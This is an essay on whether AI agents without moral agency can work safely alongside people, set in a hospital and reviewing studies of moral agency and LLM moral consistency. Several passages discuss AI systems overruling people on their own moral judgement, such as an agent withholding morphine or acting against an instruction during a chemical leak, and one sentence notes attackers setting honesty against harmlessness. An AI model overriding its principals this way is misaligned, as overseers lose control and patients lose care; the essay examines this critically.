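# Whether AI systems without moral agency can be safely embedded in human practices

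## Moral agency, human practices and what safe embedding means

Moral agency is the capacity to understand moral reasons, act on them and question them. Adult humans normally have it, and because of it they have duties. Most philosophers think that present AI systems lack it. Hospitals, offices, courts and armies nevertheless give these systems work on which people's health and liberty depend, so it matters whether something that does not understand right and wrong can work safely among people. Machines and working animals do so every day, but it is less obvious that AI systems can do so in the same way.

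A blind patient lies in a hospital bed with her guide dog beside her. An infusion pump feeds a painkiller into her vein at a fixed rate. An AI agent, a program that runs on a language model, reads her records and drafts her medication orders, which a doctor then signs. The pump could run too fast, the dog could pull her into a trolley, and the agent could draft an order for a drug she is allergic to. It would make no sense to blame the pump, the dog or the agent for hurting her. The hospital still has to make sure that all three are safe to have around, and if one of them injures her, she will want someone to answer for it.

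### What moral agency involves

Roughly, an agent is anything that can be the source of an action. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) applies a more exact definition, from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, to AI systems. List and Pettit define an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that specify how things are to be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. Their own example is a simple robot. A dog easily qualifies. Dai thinks a language model could too, with its prompt and fine-tuning serving as motivation, and a pump that corrects its own flow might also qualify. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) use a stricter definition in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They hold that a bacterium that keeps adjusting itself to survive has basic agency, whereas current AI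 systems only look goal-directed, because they pursue objectives set by other people. The dispute is real but matters little for safety. The phrase "AI agent" uses the word in a weaker engineering sense, to mean a system that takes steps towards a goal without a person directing each step.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action", meaning, roughly, something that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. Semler also warns that the term is used in different ways. Some writers apply it to whatever has obligations, others to whatever deserves praise and blame or handles moral matters competently, and something can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Moral responsibility is a narrower idea. To be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of praise, blame and demands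 for an answer because of what one did. Merely causing something is not enough. A pump with a worn valve can cause an overdose, but it is not morally responsible for it.

A moral agent must at least respond to reasons. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, illustrates this with a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. A decent passer-by who did this would be responding to a reason, that the person's arms hurt. For the robot, Véliz argues, the same fact is only an instruction. An agent can respond to a reason without spelling it out, though. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, discusses the standard case, Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Huck helps Jim because Jim is a friend and a person. Those are the right reasons, whatever Huck thinks of them, and on the philosopher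 Nomy Arpaly's account he deserves praise for acting on them.

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, requires a more reflective capacity, which she calls normative self-government. It is the capacity to ask whether one's grounds for acting are good reasons, and to act on the answer. Huck has this capacity but reaches the wrong answer because he has absorbed the morals of a slave society. According to Delon, Arpaly denies that responsibility depends on this kind of autonomy. A creature or machine that is sensitive to what matters morally but cannot step back and assess it would fall between the two views, and philosophers will disagree about whether to call it a moral agent.

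Peter Strawson started from the feelings that people have about one another's conduct. Resentment, indignation and gratitude are reactive attitudes, which respond to the good or ill will that someone shows. To feel them is to take what Strawson called the participant attitude, in which people hold each other to account. The alternative is the objective attitude, in which one predicts, manages or controls behaviour. Gary Watson added that to resent someone is already to address a demand to them, and a demand makes sense only if the other party can understand it. A nurse who swears at a pump is not making such a demand, because she does not expect the pump to understand.

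### Children and dogs

Young children and dogs clearly act but escape blame, for somewhat different reasons. Semler points out that toddlers lack moral concepts. Delon observes that when children or dogs fight at the park, adults may tell them off, but moral responsibility stays with the adults in charge. Scolding a child has a further purpose, because the child is becoming someone whom others can properly blame. Strawson therefore described the treatment of young children as a compromise that keeps shifting between the objective attitude and the participant one. A dog is not developing in this way, and neither is the bear that steals food from campers in an example from Formosa and colleagues. The bear is conscious and acts on purpose, but nobody thinks it deserves blame for the theft.

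Some philosophers think that animals can act for moral reasons. On a busy highway in Chile, a vehicle knocked a dog unconscious, and another dog wove through the traffic and dragged it to safety. The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks that a dog like the rescuer can act on a moral reason. In his view, its emotion tracks the fact that something bad is happening, even if it cannot think "this is bad". Rowlands calls such animals moral subjects. He thinks they have moral motives but lack the understanding that would make them moral agents, so it is a mistake to hold them responsible.

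Delon doubts that this middle category is stable. According to Quality of Will, a prominent theory of responsibility, people are responsible for an action when it expresses good will, ill will or indifference. Good will consists in caring about the things that are in fact morally important, which is why Huck deserves praise. But if Rowlands is right about the rescuer, the dog cares about such things too, so it also seems to be responsible for what it did. Anyone who believes in animal morality must accept this or admit that the dog's "moral reasons" are less than the phrase suggests. And if an elephant that comforts a dying companion deserves praise, then chimpanzees that kill infants could presumably deserve blame, a case that defenders of animal morality rarely discuss.

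Delon is fairly comfortable calling dogs responsible, because he thinks there is more than one kind of responsibility. An action can be attributable to someone, reflecting well or badly on them, without their being accountable to others for it. A dog can be brave, but it does not follow that anyone may demand an explanation from it. Delon says he started the paper inclined to see such distinctions as ad hoc and finished it inclined to embrace them. Watson, who drew this distinction, would not extend even attributability to dogs. Their disagreement hardly matters for the hospital, since both agree that the guide dog is not accountable to the patients and staff, and accountability is what the hospital would need from it.

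Some of the writers whom Delon discusses hold that dogs do answer to other dogs, and that what stops them from answering to people is mostly a lack of shared language and social life. The medication agent does share our language. It will produce an explanation when asked why it chose a drug, and if the drug was the wrong one, it will very likely produce an apology. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that such output is an apology only in its linguistic form. A morally serious apology expresss remorse, takes responsibility and repairs trust, and they see reasons to doubt that a chatbot is the sort of agent that can do these things. If they are right, the medication agent can use the language of accountability but, unlike dogs on the view above, cannot answer to anyone. People already blame small children when they know they shouldn't, and a machine that apologizes invites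 the same mistake.

### Whether AI systems have it

The most direct argument against moral agency in AI is that moral agency requires feeling. Véliz imagines moral zombies, creatures that behave exactly as moral people do but experience nothing, and argues that algorithms are already something like them. On this view, understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing what pain is like. Something that has never felt anything can have values only as items on a list with numerical weights, and Véliz concludes that "beings that do not value cannot act for moral reasons". More intelligence would not help, on this view. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and can talk through a moral argument, but they lack remorse and sympathy, and Véliz takes this to leave them unable to appreciate morality.

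A functionalist will ask why acting like a moral agent is not enough. Véliz gives two replies. The first is that programmers can give a machine only proxies for moral reasons. A machine told never to make people cry will refuse to vaccinate children, and if programmers add an exception for vaccines, it will fail at the next case nobody foresaw. This reply is somewhat weaker now, because developers do not write a language model's rules one by one, and a present-day model would not make the vaccination mistake. What it has learned may still be a proxy, though a much better one. The second reply is practical. If people treat algorithms as culprits, those who designed, commissioned and deployed them will escape notice and grow careless. That is a good reason to be slow to call a machine a moral agent, but it isn't evidence about whether the machine is one.

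Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, starts his argument from remorse. He imagines Adam, who has to decide whether doctors should go to great lengths to keep his comatose father alive. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, follows its suggestion, and sleeps well. Sparrow expects most people to find this shallow, though they see nothing wrong when Brian lets an app work out his mortgage. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that a moral problem, unlike a mortgage calculation, belongs to the particular person who faces it. If things turn out badly, the remorse will be Adam's, and he cannot pass it to the app. No decision belongs to a machine in this way, because nobody can make sense of the idea that guilt could blight a machine's life or forgiveness transform it.

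Much of this is persuasive as a description of Adam, but the last step is weaker. Sparrow ties remorse to faces and bodies because, without them, no amount of output could distinguish real remorse from a show of it. Where that distinction cannot be drawn, he thinks the concept of remorse does not apply. Readers who do not share this Wittgensteinian view of the mind may grant that they could never tell whether a machine felt remorse and still wonder whether it did.

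A further argument is that AI systems cannot reflect on their own ends. Formosa and colleagues point out that these systems get their "values" from training, data and feedback, and they liken the result to a person formed by an oppressive upbringing. Humans also get their values from outside, so what matters is whether the system can examine its values and change them for good reasons, which is Korsgaard's condition again. Véliz gives the example of an algorithm that picks out poor and troubled people as prospects for expensive, low-quality colleges. The algorithm cannot conclude that the work is shabby and resign. A language model can decline a task, which is a little like resigning, but it usually does so because its developers trained it to. On this argument, it could not reject that training on reflection, though it isn't clear that a hospital would want a medication agent that could.

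The main dissent dates from 2004, when Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued for a "mind-less morality". For them, an agent needs interactivity, a degree of autonomy and the ability to adapt. It is morally accountable for any good or evil of which it is the source, but morally responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. So a medication agent that drafts a lethal order may be accountable for it without being responsible. Véliz rejects this split, arguing that one cannot identify something as a moral agent without also judging it open to praise and blame. Much of this disagreement is about words, since neither side proposes to blame a machine that has no intentions. Floridi and Sanders's vocabulary lets a safety team say that the agent itself did something bad, and fix it, without having to establish intent. The risk, which Véliz sees, is that the team will look no further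 than the agent.

Semler disagrees with Véliz more fundamentally. Semler accepts a demanding account of moral agency, which requires intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, and argues that none of the four requires consciousness. Intentional action, for example, requires beliefs, desires and intentions. But someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport accordingly, without the belief feeling like anything. Many desires are similar; a teacher may want a marker to write on the board and feel nothing in particular about it. If mental states can guide action without being felt, a machine without feelings could act intentionally, and the case against artificial moral agency has to rest on something other than machines' lack of feeling.

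In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised, Semler (2025) concludes that AI systems could in principle be moral agents but that existing ones are not. Semler argues that large language models and reinforcement-learning systems lack the mental states that intentional action requires, and that they neither respond to moral reasons nor understand them. AI systems have become far more capable since January 2025, the date of the thesis. Evidence that they have beliefs and intentions would bear directly on its conclusion, but greater skill at coding or mathematics does not.

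So the philosophers who disagree most sharply about future machines agree about the medication agent, or at least about its recent predecessors. Bryson, in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, doubts that anyone could discover whether AI systems are moral agents, because societies construct both their ethical systems and their machines and have to decide what place to give AI. We can leave this question open and ask what follows for safety if the systems lack moral agency. A doctor who is sure that the medication agent is a zombie and a colleague who has doubts must still run the same ward tomorrow. If the systems turned out to have moral agency, other questions would come up, such as whether to sue them, imprison them or grant them rights.

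### What people in a practice need from one another

A social practice is a shared, rule-governed activity, such as nursing or sentencing, in which people depend on one another's conduct. For example, a doctor orders a drug, a pharmacist checks the order, a nurse brings the dose and the patient swallows it. None of them has time to redo the others' work, so each acts on the expectation that the others have done theirs.

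That expectation is reasonable only if conduct is predictable, even in cases the rules don't foresee. Conduct is never perfectly predictable, so mistakes have to be noticed and someone has to correct them, preferably before they reach the patient. When a mistake reaches her anyway, someone owes her an explanation and perhaps compensation, and that person can change whatever allowed it to happen.

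Among human staff, moral agency provides several safeguards at once. A nurse who cares about her patients follows the protocol when nobody is looking and questions it when following it would plainly hurt someone. If she gives the wrong dose, guilt pushes her to report it, and she can answer to the family for it. People also get tired, cut corners and hide their errors, so hospitals add second signatures, audits and licences. Safety among humans has never depended on moral agency alone, which is probably the best reason for optimism about AI systems that lack it. The reason for caution is that moral agents run these checks and step in when the checks don't cover a situation.

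The pump, the dog and the medication agent cannot supply conscience of their own, so the hospital has to secure the same things by other means. That gives a test. A system is safely embedded in a practice if:

1. harm from its conduct stays acceptably rare;
2. people, or devices that people maintain, catch and correct the errors that do occur;
3. some person or organisation answers for the harm that gets through.

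Doing well on one part does not make up for failing another. A medication agent might make fewer errors than doctors and still fail the third part, if the hospital, the software company and the doctor who signed each blamed the others. A system that caused a death every week would be unsafe even if an insurer paid promptly for each one. What counts as "acceptably rare" depends on how bad the harm is, how often people doing the same job cause it, and arguably whether the people exposed to the risk have had a say. For drug orders it cannot mean "never", because doctors also cause harm with theirs.

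The third part is harder to satisfy than it looks. On Dai's account of List and Pettit's view, we can hold an agent responsible only if it faced a morally significant choice, could judge the options, and had control over which one it took. Dai argues that AI systems fail this standard. The same conditions apply to the humans who work with them. The doctor who signs the agent's draft faces a choice that matters and can refuse, but whether she can judge the options depends on how much time she has and what the screen shows her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) makes the general point that technologies affect what people decide and how they decide it, which makes responsibility harder to assign. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody seems to meet the conditions.

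Some philosophers would object to using a system even if it passed all three parts. Semler argues that delegating moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even when the outputs are reliable and accurate, because what ought to be somebody's moral action becomes mere behaviour. Sparrow's worry about Adam is similar, since it doesn't depend on the app's advice being bad. Both object to handing over a certain kind of decision, however safely it is done. Their objections have more force against a machine that decides whether to continue life support than against one that drafts an order for antibiotics.

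The pump and the dog can pass the test. The pump's makers limit and test what it does, its alarm brings a nurse, and the hospital or the manufacturer answers if it fails. Domestication fitted the dog's species to life with people, and trainers then gave the dog something close to moral competence, the ability to behave in line with rules that it cannot assess. Its owner corrects it and answers for it. With the medication agent, the hospital is relying on the doctor's signature both to catch errors and to establish who answers for them. That may be too much to expect of a signature, particularly if she signs a couple of hundred drafts a day.

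## Moral competence without moral agency

Patient safety would depend less on the doctor's signature if the medication agent refused bad orders by itself. Suppose a manager who needs beds asks it to draft an order for a sedative for a patient who is merely noisy. A decent nurse would refuse. The agent might also refuse if it had been trained to, even though it didn't understand why it is wrong to drug someone for being a nuisance. Such trained good behaviour is moral competence, and how much safety it can provide depends partly on what the agent does in situations its training didn't cover.

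### Machines that act as if they were moral

Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to give machines moral standards, had plans for such a system long before language models existed. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson wrote in 2007 that the field's ultimate goal was a machine that follows an ideal ethical principle, or set of principles, in deciding what to do. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen set a more modest goal in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. They accepted that machines might never be moral agents in the way people are, and gave engineers the task of making machines act as if they were. Beavers, another writer in the field, would count a machine that acts this way as a moral agent. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* quotes his definition of a moral agent as any agent that "does the right thing morally, however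 determined".

In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Misselhorn explains a classification by the philosopher James Moor that shows how ambitious the builders were. A digital watch has moral effects because it helps people get to their appointments, but it has no ethics of its own. An aircraft's collision alarm and the alarm on the infusion pump reflect their designers' concern for safety. An explicit ethical agent, in Moor's terms, identifies the morally relevant facts of a situation and works out what to do, much as a chess program represents the board and looks for a good move. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor recommended that builders aim for explicit ethical agents. Misselhorn thinks these would need only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which function like beliefs and desires but involve no experience, and that such machines would not be responsible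 for what they did.

There are roughly three ways to build a morally competent system. In a top-down design, programmers write down moral principles, such as the utilitarian principle or Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and the software uses them to work out what to do in each case. Applying the principles to particular cases is difficult. A utilitarian machine would have to trace consequences with no natural end, and almost any new fact might matter.

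In a bottom-up design, the machine learns moral behaviour from examples, or from something like a child's upbringing, instead of starting with principles. Misselhorn objects that people can't easily predict what such a machine will do or work out why it did it, and she would confine the approach to the laboratory.

A hybrid design fixes a framework of values in advance and lets the machine learn how to apply it in a particular setting. Misselhorn has worked on one for elder care, where a machine must decide how often to remind someone to take a medicine and how long to wait before telling the family that the person hasn't moved.

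Developers build language models mostly from the bottom up, training them on an enormous amount of human writing and then on people's ratings of their answers. Some developers also write out principles for the model to follow, which makes the result a sort of hybrid. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that people used to expect moral understanding in machines to require hand-coded moral theory, values learned from people's choices, or some undiscovered equivalent of human moral learning. Ordinary training has instead produced a fair amount of moral reasoning. The approach now used outside the laboratory is therefore largely the bottom-up one, which Misselhorn wanted to keep inside it.

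### Müller's dilemma

The philosopher Luise Müller argued in 2022 that building moral machines is the wrong goal. She begins with the usual assumptions behind our thinking about how people should treat one another, which are that people are moral equals, can be hurt, and are moral agents. People vary in how vulnerable they are and how developed their moral capacities are, but she thinks they vary within a range. AI agents fall outside that range because, in her view, they have no welfare that could be harmed, no moral status and no moral agency. A ward where doctors, patients and AI agents work together is then a social system whose members differ in kind, a condition she calls deep agential diversity.

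Some people with severe brain damage will never have any moral agency, which may make them an exception to the claim about the range. They live safely among others because other people look after them and take responsibility for them, so the exception, if anything, helps Müller's case.

Building moral machines would make the diversity less deep. Müller grants that advocates of this approach don't promise a machine with a conscience, and that it is possible to follow moral rules without being responsible, as children do. Misselhorn had compared artificial moral agents to children for this reason in an earlier article. Müller thinks the comparison fails because children are expected to grow into people who judge the rules for themselves. Parents who teach a girl not to hit her brother expect her to ask one day whether the family's rules are fair, and perhaps to get some of them changed. Nobody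 expects this of a guide dog. Müller describes dogs as addressees of rules but not their authors, since a dog can learn to wait at the kerb and to leave other people's sandwiches alone, but has no say in these rules and no view of their point.

According to Müller, AI agents, like dogs, lack what Korsgaard calls normative self-government. They can still have moral competence, which may come from training, habit or even manipulation.

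Builders of moral machines who aim for human moral agency will therefore fail, because their machines cannot question the rules they follow. Those who settle for moral competence may well succeed, but they will have mistaken morality for the application of rules, when it also includes arguing about the rules and reforming them. Neither approach removes the difference in kind between humans and machines. Müller would rather accept that difference and treat AI agents somewhat as people treat domesticated animals.

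### Whether settling for competence is unsafe

The objection to settling for moral competence does not seem to be about safety, since Müller herself holds that competence is enough for safe cooperation and cites dogs as evidence. Wallach and Allen could therefore accept nearly everything she says and still pursue their goal of machines that act as if they were moral. An agent that reliably never drafts a penicillin prescription for a patient with a penicillin allergy serves her just as well whether or not it counts as a moral agent. Virtue ethicists may still object, as *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* does, that behaviour indistinguishable from a good person's may not come from the right reasons. The patient does not need the machine to act for the right reasons, though they matter for whether it deserves admiration.

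But the capacities that Müller finds missing contribute to safety when a rule is bad. Suppose the hospital's protocol sets a standard dose that slowly harms patients with weak kidneys. Nurses who see those patients get worse will object, someone will investigate, and the protocol will change. A merely competent agent will apply the bad protocol more faithfully than the nurses did. Müller's answer, that people keep making and revising the rules, seems right, but it works only if they still see enough cases to notice when a rule is doing harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, raise a related worry, borrowed from Shannon Vallor, that people who hand moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. A doctor who has signed the agent's drafts for five years may no longer be able to spot the problem with the kidneys.

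The other half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because an attempt can fall short of an ideal and still be worthwhile. A pharmacist who aims never to make a mistake will still make some, but probably fewer than a colleague who aims lower. To show that builders shouldn't aim at moral agency, Müller would have to show that the attempt gains nothing or does harm, and she shows neither. Her argument also depends on the premise that AI agents cannot take a critical view of their rules. That premise was easy to accept when her example of an advanced system was GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

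### Criticising a rule and being governed by the criticism

When asked whether hospitals should ever restrain confused patients, a language model can now give arguments, several objections and a proposal for a better rule, which no dog can do. If reflecting on a rule means producing a competent assessment of it, Müller's premise is false.

Korsgaard's definition also requires the creature to act on its assessment. Suppose the medication agent writes a convincing critique of the sedation protocol and, five minutes later, drafts an order for a sedative under that same protocol. Its assessment has not regulated its conduct. People can fail in the same way, as many smokers can explain why nobody should smoke. We still say that a smoker has the capacity, because she sometimes acts on such conclusions and can be ashamed when she doesn't. To say the same of the agent, we would need some evidence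 that its conclusions ever affect what it does.

*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) distinguishes conforming to a norm from being committed to it. For example, a person can be committed to acting on climate change and admit that she does too little. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein takes commitment to involve a readiness to criticise oneself, or to accept criticism, and to try to do better. Evidence of this readiness is hard to get from a language model, because it will produce self-criticism whenever someone asks for it. Looking inside the model for beliefs about what it ought to do is no easier, since the available methods for finding beliefs fail on things as simple as negation.

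Fleig-Goldstein therefore proposes a test based on behaviour. A system is committed to an aim if, when its internal limits change, it adapts how it works to keep serving the aim as well as those limits allow. Suppose the hospital cuts the computing time the medication agent has for each order. An agent committed to preventing overdoses would use the time it had to check the dangerous drugs. One that had only learned a routine might run the same checks in the same sequence until time ran out.

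Fleig-Goldstein's test would be useful, and it would be hard to pass by reciting the right phrases. But it measures how firmly a system holds on to an aim, and Korsgaard's capacity includes giving up an aim that turns out to be bad. A system could do very well on the test while serving a terrible protocol, so the test would reveal at most part of what Müller says is missing.

Little direct evidence exists on whether a model's stated principles predict its behavior. *Position* (2026), which reviews existing tests, cites a survey by Snoswell and colleagues of papers on moral competence in language models. Some of those papers assess the justifications that models give, but they mostly check surface features, such as consistency, or collect people's ratings. They do not test whether the reasoning supports the decision. Müller's premise is therefore harder to support than it was in 2022, but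 nobody has properly refuted it.

### What models know and how steady their verdicts are

Researchers use "moral competence" in more than one sense, which makes their results easy to misread. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which is close to Müller's meaning. Julia Haas and colleagues, in a 2026 article in *Nature*, mean something stronger, the capacity to produce acceptable answers for morally appropriate reasons. They contrast it with moral performance, which is just producing the answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that present models lack competence if the word implies motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Haas and colleagues think proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale,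 according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works. A model that gets the right answers by imitation may do well in every test but badly in cases that don't resemble the tests.

The most encouraging results concern knowledge. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) is a collection of moral dilemmas with marking schemes, in which professional philosophers listed what a good analysis of each case should contain. Models did worse than their other abilities might suggest, and their scores in mathematics, coding and science did not predict their results.

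Zhu and Lazar suspected that the comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had written checklists while the models had written essays, and an essay can't mention everything. They asked models to write checklists for 100 of the cases, and had another model judge how much of the philosophers' content these contained. Claude Opus 4.6's checklists captured 89.0 per cent, against a score of 70.9 for its essays, and GPT-5.4's captured 88.0 per cent, against 68.2. The models also listed many considerations that the philosophers had left out. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' checklists broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. When they rewrote these, the models' essay scores rose by 18.4 points on average.

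These results are good, but one is odd. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, captured 86.2 per cent with its checklists, more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its essays scored only 53.5. It seems that even a weak model can list what matters in a dilemma, and that models differ mainly in how well they turn the list into a judgement. Zhu and Lazar likewise say that writing a checklist demonstrates knowledge, while organising an answer is a separate ability. Fortunately, the medication agent would probably recognise the patient's refusal of a drug as morally relevant, but the refusal might not determine what it drafts.

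A verdict based on the moral features of a case should not change when the case is reworded. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. One model rewrote each post in eleven ways without changing the underlying conflict, and four others gave some 129,000 verdicts. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about the same share that changed when the models were asked the same thing again. Telling the story from a different point of view, or in a different voice, flipped 24.3 per cent.

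One of the posts came from a man whose girlfriend had asked for a cup of Earl Grey. Caffeine makes her anxious, so he asked if she was sure, which upset her. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. A person might also warm less to a man who sounds sure of himself, so this isn't a purely mechanical failure, but he did the same thing in both versions.

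The way of asking mattered even more. On the unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts. This is some of the better evidence on whether a model's stated reasons predict its decisions. If a model gives its verdict and then its reasons, there is a fair chance that it would have reached a different verdict had it written the reasons first. Models built to think at length before answering still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts across such changes in procedure. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The flips were concentrated in the doubtful cases. When a model's original verdict was that the other party was at fault, rewriting the post flipped fewer than one in ten, but about four in ten of these verdicts differed between procedures.

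Judging strangers' quarrels is quite different from running part of a hospital. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine frontier models as agents that had to act. In one of three simulated jobs, the agent monitors an industrial plant and detects a leak. It has been told not to intervene without a manager's approval, but an engineer is asking it to intervene now, and waiting may let chemicals escape. The researchers wrote every scenario in five wordings and at five levels of severity, which for the leak ranged from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. They ran each combination a hundred times, and also ran versions in which everyone concerned agreed on what the agent should do.

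Libert and colleagues did not mark either choice as correct in the ambiguous versions. They tested whether the agent chose the same way regardless of wording, whether its choices moved in one direction as the stakes rose, whether they were more predictable than a coin toss, and whether it avoided options that everybody involved rejected. No model passed all four tests across all three jobs. In the worst case, changing the wording alone took a model from almost never taking the action to nearly always taking it, a difference of 99 percentage points.

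They conclude that language-model agents are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. Three dilemmas, each with a single scripted decision, are limited evidence for that, and an agent that switches between two defensible options may not harm anyone. The finding is a bigger problem for testing. If a hospital tested its agent on one wording of a difficult case, it would learn little about what the agent does when a nurse describes the same case differently.

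Other studies found more stability. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes choices such as whether to move a spaniel or an unframed watercolour out of the rain first. Paraphrasing 262 such prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in four models, though the paper warns that other rewordings might. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), irrelevant noise changed how many moral features eight models listed but left the substance of the lists much the same. Perhaps models are consistent about what matters in a case but much less consistent about which consideration should take priority, which would also fit Zhu and Lazar's results.

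A model can give consistent moral verdicts and still judge badly. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was trained on moral argument. Before training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of highly ambiguous cases, compared with 6.6 per cent afterwards. But when the model was shown quarrels as told by each side, it sided with the narrator both times in 45.3 per cent of cases before training and 44.0 per cent after. Training had made the model more decisive but no better at judging. Putting four well-chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt worked better, reducing this side-taking to 26.8 per cent of cases. Randomly chosen examples also made the verdicts steadier, but they did not reduce the side-taking.

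### Cases that nobody foresaw

This matters most in situations that no rule or training example covers. Allen, Wallach and a colleague argued that machines will need their own "ethical subroutines" as they work more independently and in more settings, because engineers cannot foresee every situation. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz went further, calling morally competent robots the only way to minimise harm to people. Véliz's vaccination example raises a doubt about this argument, because unfamiliar cases are also where one would expect an imitation of a moral agent to fail. The philosopher Raphaël Millière similarly worries that training gives language models surface habits, such as refusing certain requests, but not the ability to resolve a conflict between two norms in a new case, a concern that Fleig-Goldstein takes up. An attacker can exploit this weakness by setting honesty against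 harmlessness.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it is a mistake to assume that a machine needs moral agency to be safe. Lawnmowers can cut off a foot, so they were fitted with blade guards. Lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. A therapy dog in a care home is trained to be safe around frail people, and no one demands that it reason about ethics. They also describe Corti, a program that has no moral role even though it is used where lives are at stake. It listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and passes what it finds to the human operator, who decides what to do.

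Their answer to the problem of novelty is to restrict where an unpredictable machine can operate. Nobody could predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, but it didn't matter because all it could do was play Go. Go is safe, though, because nothing on the board can hurt anyone. A hospital ward is also a restricted setting, and people die there. Restriction makes surprises on a ward rarer, but it can't make them harmless.

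They are more persuasive about the danger of a machine that acts on its own moral judgement, though one of their examples also supports the other side. A couple have been drinking at home, the man becomes violent, and the woman runs to her car, which detects alcohol on her breath and won't start. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the case to show how hard it is to say what a machine that prevents misuse ought to do. But it is also an argument for giving the car more judgement, since it applied a crude rule and a wiser car would have let her go. The difficulty is that any drunk driver with a good story could also persuade a car that could respond to her plea. Models are poorly suited to making this decision because they so often side with whoever is telling the story.

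A machine's moral judgement would also be hard to check. If it were better than ours, the machine would sometimes be right when it disagreed with us. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that we have no agreed standard for recognising those cases, so we would have to take the machine's superiority on faith. Suppose the medication agent withheld morphine from a dying man on moral grounds. The doctor couldn't tell whether this was a profound insight or a software fault. A machine that sometimes acts on mistaken moral judgements adds a source of harm that the pump and the dog don't have. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins concluded that companies should call their products safe robots and drop the word "moral", and they wanted a moratorium on selling any that claimed ethical reasoning skills. Language models that will discuss ethics with anyone have since made that proposal outdated.

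Misselhorn replies that ethics is more than safety. The safest care robot would forbid an old man wine and pizza and watch him day and night, and he would have good reason to hate it. A machine that works closely with people has to take their wishes into account, but it can do this without being allowed to overrule anyone. Wallach and Allen treated sensitivity to moral considerations and freedom to act as separate dimensions. An autopilot has a lot of independence and almost no moral sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, is the reverse. A medication agent closer to MedEthEx would detect that a sedative seems to be for the ward's convenience, tell the doctor, and leave the decision to her. The studies suggest that models are fairly good at detecting such problems.

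An agent facing an unforeseen case must also recognise that the case is beyond its competence. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues count this among the skills of wisdom. Their example is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. They argue that AI systems are particularly weak at managing their own thinking in this way, and that improving at it would make them safer in unfamiliar surroundings. This ability is much more modest than moral agency, since a system could recognise when to hand over a case without understanding why cruelty is wrong.

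Handing a decision to a manager takes time, though, and in Libert and colleagues' chemical plant example, the leak may spread while the agent waits. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the agent may act alone in such an emergency, because an agent left to decide for itself may act or wait depending on how the engineer phrases the request.

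## How tools and working animals are made safe

Years before the infusion pump reached the ward, engineers decided what it would do in an emergency. If air gets into the tube, the pump stops and sounds an alarm, even if the nurse on duty would prefer otherwise. Trainers prepared the guide dog just as carefully but with quite different methods, which Müller wants to adapt for AI.

### The infusion pump

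The manufacturer of an infusion pump starts with a specification, which states what the pump is for, which rates it can deliver and how far the actual flow may differ from the displayed rate. The specification lets people agree on what counts as a failure. If a nurse sets the pump to five millilitres an hour and it delivers eight, people can judge it faulty without attributing any intentions to it.

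Engineers can then run pumps for a long time and count the failures. A long test can show that a pump rarely fails, though not that it never does. If each infusion has the same small chance p of going wrong, the chance of n infusions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose 3,000 test infusions all succeed. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of this result would be only about 5 per cent, so engineers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. To support a claim of one in a million, they would need about three million infusions without a failure. The calculation assumes that infusions in the laboratory resemble those on the ward. This is roughly true for a pump, because a motor pushes fluid through a tube in much the same way in both places.

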